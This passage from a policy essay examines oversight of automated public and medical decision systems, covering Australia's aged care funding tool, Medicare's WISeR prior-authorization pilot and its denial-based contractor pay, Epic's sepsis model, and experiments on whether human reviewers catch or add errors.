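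Rae also offered the number of appeals as reassurance, but it does not show how often the tool is wrong, because nobody knows what share of wronged people ask for a review. By March there had been 800 requests out of 180,000 assessments, less than half a percent. That is consistent with the tool placing 1% of people too low, which would give 1,800 people grounds to complain, or 10%, which would give 18,000. Hindustan Times pointed out that people often do not know the reasoning behind their score, so many cannot judge whether to ask. A review can also take 90 days, a long time for a frail person. By Rae's account, though, a new assessment cannot reduce anyone's budget, so people need not be deterred by the risk of losing money.

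The later figures are less reassuring. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since November, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is roughly ten times as many a month. By early June the department had finalised 606. It had changed or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, so 59% of the cases it decided on their merits ended in a change. Another 215 people had withdrawn, 102 requests had no legal standing, and the other 65 finalised requests have no stated outcome.

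Neither the 59% nor the half a percent measures the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. Clinicians could estimate it much better by reassessing 400 people chosen at random. If one result in ten were wrong, their estimate would usually fall within 3 percentage points of the truth. Even when someone asks for a review, the law requires the funding level to follow the prescribed rules, so a reviewer can presumably correct a wrong entry but not a rule that gives dementia too little weight.

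Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produce a result, and described the tool as a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce results from it. He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

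Several of Anderson's findings bear on whether a successful complaint helps anyone else. Social Mag (2026) reported that the department made too little use of complaints to detect malfunctions. The department had also not checked that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. It defended the tool by citing the 2023 trials and more than 200,000 later assessments, but Anderson said the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. In a passage quoted by Orange City Life, he wrote that officials had not understood, and perhaps still did not understand, important parts of the law and rules they had drawn up for the tool.

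Anderson did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. Orange City Life's report that many outcomes were inappropriate is based on concerns people raised with him, not a count. He described one family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case shows how serious the effects of a low place in the queue can be, but not how many others are in her position. SBS had earlier found no public data on the tool's accuracy.

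In reply to his call for an override, the department pointed to a narrower route for complex cases, which the government expects to open in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. The government has also ordered an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. It had already set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

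In July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor Party voting against it (Egan 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill cannot become law without the lower house, where Labor has a majority. In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow an override at the point of assessment, and extended its inquiry by a year (Head Topics, *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). Outside bodies documented the tool's problems within a year, far sooner than outside scrutiny stopped Robodebt, but none of them can order the department to fix the problems.

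The Inspector-General doubts that complaints can ever be the main safeguard. In her submission, which covers home care complaints in general, she argues that they place an undue burden on older people, particularly those who are vulnerable or have lived through trauma, and that a rights-based system should not wait for complaints after harm has occurred. The appeal figures are consistent with her view. People who are confused, exhausted or without family to help are the least likely to ask for a higher level, though they are the most likely to need one.

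### Being picked for a check

In 2021–22, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began a trial of a machine-learning model that looks for likely fraud in claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to cover the weeks before the first payment. The model selects claims for review, and a member of staff decides each one. The department relied on that human decision when it judged the model reasonable to use. Its own fairness analysis, which *The Guardian* published in 2024, had found that the model wrongly selected claims from some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

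An honest claimant whom the model selects still has to answer questions, find documents and perhaps wait for money needed for rent. Once the payment arrives, the claimant has no adverse decision to appeal.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 3,000 of them are committing fraud. A model flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,500 are fraudulent and 3,500 are honest. Checking 5,000 claims at random would catch only about 150 frauds and subject 4,850 honest people to a check. In total, the model is better for both taxpayers and honest claimants, which is a serious argument for using it. But random checks fall evenly across groups, and the model's checks may not. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the honest claimants but receives 1,050 of the 3,500 wrong flags. Its members have an 11% chance of a needless check, compared with under 3% for everybody else. If their circumstances don't change,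 the same people may be checked each time they apply.

None of those 1,050 people can detect the pattern, because each knows only that an official asked for a bank statement. The department cannot easily give full notice and reasons, because telling claimants which traits raised their scores would also tell fraudsters what to change. The first two steps of contestability therefore conflict with the purpose of the system, whatever the department's motives. An inspector who can see the model in confidence can avoid this conflict by comparing wrong flags across groups without publishing the scoring. Mixing a few randomly chosen claims in with the flagged ones would help, since they show how much fraud exists among people the model would have ignored.

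### "This was not AI"

Robodebt applied arithmetic that people had written down. HelloCare reported that the aged care department insists its tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence, which is correct by the usual definitions. Critics of the case for stronger oversight can fairly object that its worst examples come from ordinary software and are not evidence about systems that learn from data.

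The objection has a limited effect, because most of the harm in these cases came from what the agencies did around the software. They made people disprove a debt, kept adverse rulings private and removed the official who could say no. An agency can do all of this with a learned model. The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from data, and its officials had no explanation to work from, while the affected parents had no remedy. Australia is also extending the approach to its disability insurance scheme, which is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate people's budgets, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A duty to explain decisions that applied only to AI would cover neither Robodebt nor the aged care tool.

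Decisions are harder to explain when they come from a learned model than from a rules-based system. In a rules-based system the reason is the rule, and a lawyer who knows that Robodebt divided annual income by 26 needs nothing more to show the mistake. Suppose a model flags anyone who scores above 50, and a claimant scores 53, with eight factors each adding 4 points. Removing any one of the eight would have prevented the flag, so the agency could truthfully name any of them as the reason, and it might choose the least embarrassing. Real models are even harder to explain, because each factor's effect depends on the others.

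Correcting every decision affected by the same fault is also harder. Once the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, the department could search its records for debts that relied on it. When a model has used nationality, the agency has to work out who would not have been checked without it. Engineers could blank out nationality and rerun the old cases, or train a new model without it, but the two methods may clear different people. The new model may also learn to use postcode or family size as a proxy, and so still flag some people because of their nationality.

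Learned models are easier to test for bias than officials are. Engineers can rerun a model on every claim on file with the applicants' nationalities switched in an afternoon, but nobody can make a caseworker decide last year's claims again that way. The aged care tool shows that simple rules can be just as opaque as a learned model when an agency does not publish them. An agency could therefore tell the public a good deal about a learned model if it wanted to. But claimants cannot run the test themselves, because it requires the model, the past cases and the legal power to demand both.

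## Independence: when deployers and contractors judge their own systems

Agencies that use AI systems and the companies that build them usually hold the evidence that claimants lack, and many test the systems themselves. Governments would have little reason to pay for institutional oversight if those tests were as trustworthy as an outsider's.

Here, an independent tester has no financial stake in the result. It can see the system's inputs and outputs and what later happened to the people affected. It can also publish its findings without the organization being tested suppressing or rewriting them.

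A test can fail the public if any of its three parts is missing. The law firm that examined Robodebt in 2018 saw enough to reach the right answer, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. People who score hurricane forecasts have all three without any legal power, because everyone can see where a storm went.

Self-testing can mislead even if nobody lies. Suppose a supplier's model catches half of the patients who have some condition, and the supplier tests it at ten hospitals with 100 such patients each. Each result has a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance alone. On average, the best of the ten results will be about 1.54 standard errors too high, or roughly 58%. If the supplier publishes only that result, the model will look better than it is, even though the supplier reported that test accurately.

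### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and has rarely required them to get permission first, a step called prior authorization. In 2023, less than 1% of spending on outpatient and doctors' services was subject to it, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

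On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy. In each of six states, a private technology company uses AI to help review requests for these services.

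CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process. A doctor sends a request with the patient's records, either directly to the state's contractor or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. The contractor uses its software and clinical staff to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. If the request meets those rules, the contractor issues an approval that lasts 120 days. If not, a clinician must review the file before the contractor can deny the request. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or within two if delay could endanger the patient.

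After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss the case with a specialist reviewer. A doctor can also provide the service without a request and send in the bill, but the claims processor then holds the bill while the contractor reviews the records.

Patients can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until the doctor has provided the service. After a refusal, the doctor must warn the patient in writing, before providing the service, that Medicare may not pay. A patient who gives up at that point never gets a decision to appeal.

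### What a wrongful denial pays

CMS pays a contractor for denials but not for approvals. For each denial that stands, CMS takes the average Medicare payment for that service in the area, subtracts a discount for the share of claims that ordinary checks already refused before the pilot, and pays the contractor 25% of the remainder, adjusted for quality. The contractor loses the money if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days, or if an appeal later overturns the denial.

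Suppose Medicare pays $2,000 on average for a procedure and the discount is 10%. A denial that stands earns the contractor $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $450. In one quarter, the contractor receives 1,000 requests, of which 300 break the rules and 700 meet them. If it decides every request correctly, it earns 300 × $450 = $135,000.

Now suppose the contractor also wrongly denies 100 of the 700 good requests. It earns another $450 for each denial that stands and spends perhaps $50 on a second review for each one it has to reverse. It also risks a lower quality score, but low scores cut pay by only 5–10%, according to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. The last column assumes that auditors notice the errors and CMS cuts all of the quarter's pay by 10%.

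| Wrongful denials reversed | Gain or loss, no pay cut | Gain or loss, 10% pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | +$35,000 | +$17,900 |
| 50 of 100 | +$20,000 | +$4,250 |
| 80 of 100 | +$5,000 | −$9,400 |
| 100 of 100 | −$5,000 | −$18,500 |

Without a pay cut, a contractor profits from wrongful denials unless doctors and patients get about 90% of them overturned. With the cut, the break-even point falls to about 59%. The safeguard works only if most people challenge wrongful denials, and in private Medicare plans most don't. KFF, a health policy research group, found that people appealed 11.7% of those plans' prior authorization denials in 2023, although the plans fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials. Resubmitting a WISeR request is easier than appealing, so more wrongful denials may be corrected, but the contractor still keeps its fee whenever a discouraged patient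 goes without the service.

Staff must decide how to treat a file with a missing scan, and engineers must decide how readily the software flags a request for refusal. If a refusal earns $450 and the alternative earns nothing, these small decisions may drift towards refusal without any manager planning it.

Reversing a denial also does not make up for the patient's wait. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington State who could not walk because of back pain. The contractor took three weeks to deny the injection his doctor had prescribed, and getting it approved took four more. The approval would have cancelled the contractor's fee, but Edgerly had already waited seven weeks.

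### What the evidence shows so far

The best evidence of WISeR's effect on care is a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the change in use of the targeted services in the six states with the change everywhere else, which removes trends common to the whole country. In the first six months, epidural injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5% relative to the other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026).

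TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* rounds the fall to about 20%, which fits the smaller group of services. Weighted by the number of visits, the two results imply a combined fall of about 16%. Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, so WISeR is the likely cause. But the researchers did not measure medical need, and Neprash said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The fall includes patients whose doctors never asked for approval, and some whose treatment was only delayed.

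The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March under freedom of information law. The first records it obtained showed that two contractors had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, had denied more than it approved. These figures do not show how many denials were wrong. CMS's guide also allows denials because of technical errors or missing documents, so some denials may reflect poor paperwork in a new process.

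Hanson (2026) reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the records also include letters in which CMS itself raised problems with four of the six contractors between January and March. The list of contractors below comes from Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

| State | Contractor | What CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
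| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter among the released records |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter among the released records |

Genzeon accepted responsibility and told CMS that it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical faults during a compressed start and denied that the faults had affected clinical review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software worked. Innovaccer earned nothing from those approvals, so the pay formula gave it a reason to start issuing denials as soon as it could.

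Hanson points out that the letters do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. Hospitals in Washington gave the most detailed account of the effect on patients. In their state association's April survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

Before the launch, CMS's own actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. EFF lists the actuary's estimates among the released records. EFF had also asked for any tests of the contractors' technology for accuracy, bias or invented content, but its list of released records includes none. CMS is still handing over records, so such tests may exist.

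In May, GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should first have sent Congress the notice that launched WISeR. The claims processors still issue the formal decisions, but they must follow the contractor's finding, so the notice in effect moved authority over these claims to companies that use new technology and earn more when Medicare pays less. GAO found that this could change which claims succeed, but it did not audit any decisions and called the effect on coverage in practice unclear.

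GAO also compared two other groups that review Medicare claims. Medicare pays claims processors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Recovery auditors earn a share of what they save, but they review bills that Medicare has already paid, so their mistakes reduce doctors' income after the patient has been treated. Under WISeR, reviewers both earn a share of the savings and make their decisions before treatment.

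### The agency's case

Medicare wastes money on some of these services. The 13 kinds of service cost Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF figures that Financial Express reported. Skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, accounted for $10.3 billion of that. Their average price per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reported that the health department's inspector general had warned of "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse" in this spending.

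Unneeded procedures also hurt people. Implanting a nerve stimulator, for example, requires surgery. Doctors are not independent either, because a clinic that earns a fee for each injection gains from approval, just as the contractor gains from refusal. Before WISeR, few people checked the clinic's judgment in advance.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists the pilot's protections. A clinician reviews every denial, and CMS audits the contractors' decisions and can dismiss a contractor that makes too many errors. Contractors bear the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one fee per patient for the same service. The pilot excludes emergency care, and doctors whose requests nearly always succeed can earn an exemption from review.

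CMS can also cite earlier trials. Its *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that prior authorization cut Medicare's payments in those trials, and that quality of care and access did not suffer in one for repeated ambulance journeys.

These are good reasons to review claims before Medicare pays, but they are weaker reasons to pay the reviewers for refusals. In Medicare's existing prior authorization schemes, the claims processors review the requests and have no share in the savings. The spending figures also match the pilot only partly. Skin substitutes make up 83% of the national cost, but WISeR includes them only in those of its six states where the claims processor already has a written coverage policy for them. Epidural injections, by contrast, made up about 72% of the visits in the JAMA comparison.

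The clinician's signature is a useful check only to the extent that the clinician has the time and freedom to disagree with the software. It is also not an independent check, because the clinician works for the contractor.

AI may matter less here than how the contractors are paid. An unnamed engineer at one contractor told Think Global Health (*AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*) that the technology performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. The engineer also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which conflicts with CMS's own description. If the engineer is right about the software, a contractor using ordinary software under the same contract would have the same reason to deny care.

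### Who is independent enough to judge WISeR

| Body | Stake in the result | Evidence it has used | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Earn money from denials that stand | Full files on their own cases | Report to CMS |
| CMS | No fee, but it designed the pilot and plans to expand it | Contractors' data and its own audits | Released its warning letters only after a lawsuit |
| Neprash and Barnett | None in the contractors' pay | Counts of services, not denied requests | Free to publish |
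| EFF | None, though it campaigns on the issue | Documents that CMS releases | Free to publish |
| GAO | None | Legal and policy documents | Publishes its decisions |

No body in the table has yet combined all three parts of independence. CMS comes closest to seeing everything, and its letters show it was willing to confront its contractors within weeks. But in February it did not tell doctors and patients in New Jersey that 459 cases were stuck. The law authorising the pilot requires CMS to evaluate it and publish the results, and CMS has hired outside evaluators. Their pay doesn't depend on denials, but they work for the agency whose programme they are judging.

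An earlier inquiry shows what a tester with all three parts can do. The health department's inspector general has legal power to obtain records and publishes its findings. In 2022 it reported that the private insurers that run Medicare plans had denied care that met Medicare's rules, a finding that Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* cited. Its reviewers re-examined a random sample of 250 denied requests from 15 of the largest insurers and found that 13% met the rules. A similar sample of WISeR denials would show how many were wrong, which neither the JAMA letter nor the lawsuit could establish.

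Congress may end the pilot before anyone takes that sample. A House committee approved a ban on spending for WISeR in June, though the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. The temporary law that keeps the government funded expires on 11 December, and opponents of the pilot could attach the ban to its replacement.

### Hospitals that test their own models

Hospitals have a better reason than WISeR's contractors to test well, because they don't earn a fee each time a risk score is wrong, and a bad score harms their own patients. The survey cited earlier, which found that 82% of hospitals test for accuracy, is therefore a fairer way to judge self-testing.

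ONC, the federal office for health information technology that published the survey, counted a hospital in the 82% if it had tested at least one of its predictive models. A smaller share had tested most or all of them.

| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Tested any model | Tested all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

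In ONC's 2023 figures, 80% of hospitals had evaluated at least one model for accuracy and 73% for bias, but 63% and 44% had done so for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested one model out of twenty counts only toward the first pair of figures. This difference probably explains why another study of the same survey reports lower rates. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes University of Minnesota research on the 2023 answers, in which 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those rates nearly match ONC's figures for all or most models. The two-point gap in accuracy may come from how each team weighted the answers or handled blanks.

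Testing improved in a year by the stricter measure, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models. That share rose by 13 points for bias and 8 points for accuracy.

Many of the other hospitals did not know. When asked whether their models had been checked for bias, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know", and 18% did so for monitoring after launch, even though the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about 3 to 5% of hospitals reported no testing at all on any of the three questions.

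The survey did not ask how hospitals tested, what they found, or whether they then changed or withdrew a model. A hospital could answer yes whether it had carefully studied its own patients or only read the supplier's sales material. The Minnesota researchers also found that hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, tested more often. Poorer hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, so they rely more on the supplier's claims but check them less often.

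### A sepsis model and its supplier

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that can kill quickly, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its own documents, Epic reported that the model's area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, was between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

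*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model also added little, because doctors had already spotted many of the cases it caught. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about 7% of the sepsis cases.

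Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before relying on it, and that the researchers had not done so. Part of the gap also arose because Epic had trained the model on billing codes for sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Epic's figures could therefore be correct by its own definition, yet a hospital could learn little from them about how much warning it would get.

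The testers worked at a hospital that used the model, but they had no stake in its sales, had the patients' records and could publish in a medical journal. They were not government inspectors. In this case, independence from the supplier was enough and did not require a new institution.

Epic has since changed the model. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan result therefore does not measure the version that hospitals buy now. Federal rules also require suppliers of certified health records to disclose information about their predictive tools, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, October 2026). That review still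 counts poorly validated sepsis tools among the documented failures of hospital AI, because the many alerts make staff slower to respond to real ones.

### Do deployers know their systems best?

Deployers often reply that outsiders cannot judge a system without knowing the patients, the staff and the daily work around it. The medical evidence gives them considerable support. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on clinical AI after its development and found that whether a model stays trustworthy depends on where and how a hospital uses it. The mix of patients, the way staff record data and the pattern of work can all change its performance. A model could therefore pass a single national test and still fail in a particular hospital. Epic advises training on local patients for the same reason.

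A deployer that knows a system well may still not report what it knows. WISeR's contractors know more about their denials than anyone, but their pay depends on those denials standing. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies that met their criteria, and few of those followed a system in live use. They searched only peer-reviewed work in English, so hospitals may have run many more tests without publishing them. If so, other hospitals with the same model cannot learn from the results.

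Local knowledge and independent judgment can come from different people. In a financial audit, the company keeps the books, but the auditor chooses which entries to check. A hospital could likewise run the tests on its own patients while an outside body sets the definition of sepsis in advance, picks the sample of cases and publishes the result whatever it is. In the inspector general's study of insurers, the insurers similarly supplied the files but did not choose them.

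Such a body could also compare results across deployers. A single hospital that finds a model performing poorly cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its own records, but results from fifty hospitals would show which. In ONC's survey, 90% of hospitals that use the leading health records supplier have predictive AI, and four in five hospitals with predictive AI get some of it from their records supplier. A fault in one supplier's model can therefore affect patients in many hospitals, including small ones with no staff who could test it.

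## Human oversight: what a reviewer can and cannot catch

A hospital that has never tested its model can still say that a doctor or nurse reads each alert before anyone treats the patient. Benefits agencies and banks cite similar reviewers. Premise 2 of the argument is that an organization's internal checks do not reliably catch faults in the systems it deploys. If these reviewers caught most faults, that premise would be false for many systems.

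People oversee AI systems in three roles. An approver must agree to each output before it takes effect, like the clinicians who review WISeR's denials. A monitor watches the system as it runs and can step in, like the specialist behind the wheel when Waymo tests its software on a freeway. A limit-setter decides beforehand what the system may do and when it must stop, without looking at individual outputs. Examples are an engineer who caps how far a controller can open a valve and a manager who sets the largest position a trading program may hold.

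Most rules rely on approvers and monitors. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. In all of them, the person's job is to judge individual cases. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

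Lawmakers hope that requiring an official to approve a system's decisions will combine the machine's consistency with the official's flexibility. The requirement is easy to follow, because an agency can add a signature to a process without changing the software. Limits on a system's use are harder to write into a general law. Whoever sets them needs test data and engineers to learn how the system fails, and may conclude that the agency should not use it for some cases at all.

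### When review adds errors

Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers read every decision, catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct decisions. They fix 200 errors and miss 300, but they also create 285 new ones (3% of 9,500), so the total rises from 500 to 585.

Call the model's error rate *e*, the share of errors that reviewers catch *c*, and the share of correct outputs they wrongly overturn *f*. After review the error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which is lower than *e* only if

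*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the outputs that reviewers overturn are wrong. In the example, 200 of the 485 overturned outputs were wrong, or 41%. The same reviewers would reduce errors if the model were wrong in more than about 7% of cases. The better the model, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. They must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one if the model errs 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it errs 1% of the time.

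The condition counts all errors equally and assumes that reviewers replace each wrong output with the right one. If the errors they fix do 1.5 times as much harm as the ones they introduce, review is worthwhile in the example, since 200 × 1.5 is 300. An agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments could let reviewers overturn only refusals.

An agency could also choose which cases reviewers read. Suppose 350 of the model's 500 errors fall among the 2,000 claims it is least certain about. Reviewers who read only those claims fix 140 errors and create about 50, so the total drops to about 410 with a fifth of the work. They never see the other 150 errors, which the model made with more confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related arrangement for American food benefits, in which AI flags probable payment errors and staff correct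 them. When staff corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, instead of the 80% first assumed, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by checking flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary reviews, which also find errors the AI missed, brought the number to 24.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, makes reviewers catch fewer errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

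| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Error rate above which their review would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 28% |

The last column applies the condition above to the two measured rates. No hospital would buy a system that is wrong 28% of the time, so on these figures even the most experienced readers would have made a usable system worse. The thresholds are rough because radiologists often disagree about such ratings for reasons unrelated to AI, and because the researchers planted far more errors than a real product should make.

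Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan who could consult ChatGPT while diagnosing written cases. Some received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors, according to AI-Rx, a newsletter on health care. If the whole gap arose in the three flawed cases, bad advice lowered scores by about 23 points in each. Both groups had AI, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

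*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports more mixed results from a trial that did include unaided doctors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain questioned simulated patients by voice in 260 deliberately difficult consultations. In about half of these, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and included the right one in 74.6% of the assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others.

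When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the assisted doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who never saw the suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms mislead doctors and software alike. Automation bias could therefore explain only the 17-point difference, and with so few cases that difference could still be chance. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

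### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found professionals who did this while absorbing some of the AI's bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict the results from each person's characteristics. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

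Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people as job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned money according to how one of the people they chose had performed. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

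The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average professionals with an AI earned no more than those without one. The AI still influenced which applicants they favoured. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce their nationality bias.

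The incentives may explain part of this. The generic models predicted performance more accurately (about 91% against 85%), so a professional who discounted their predictions about women risked losing money. But recruiters at work are under similar pressure, and in follow-up interviews the participants put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes a related habit among Dutch police officers. In an experiment, they followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition may help officers with sound judgment reject bad advice, but it may also lead prejudiced officers to reject fair advice.

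### Where reviewers improved results

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect by the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Even Green cites an evaluation in which the staff who screen the reports overrode many of its errors, probably because they knew things the score left out, such as what the caller had said. In his other examples, human review worked less well. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more of them.

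Laboratory results may also exaggerate how readily people copy a machine at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot prepared some real patients for their specialist appointments. The researchers compared the doctors' notes with and without its help and found no systematic difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weak evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had barely read the chatbot's reports.

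Whether a reviewer improves results depends on the comparison. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model either rejected much of its good advice or did not get the model to provide it. Written cases make the model look better than it would in a clinic, where patients' information is not already summarized. Still, a hospital that gives its doctors AI should compare their results with their earlier results, while an agency that adds reviewers to its AI should compare the combined results with those of the AI alone. The Spanish trial provides only the first comparison.

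### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Besides objecting to the low catch rate, Green argues that requiring a reviewer allows an agency to adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust by itself, and then blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails.

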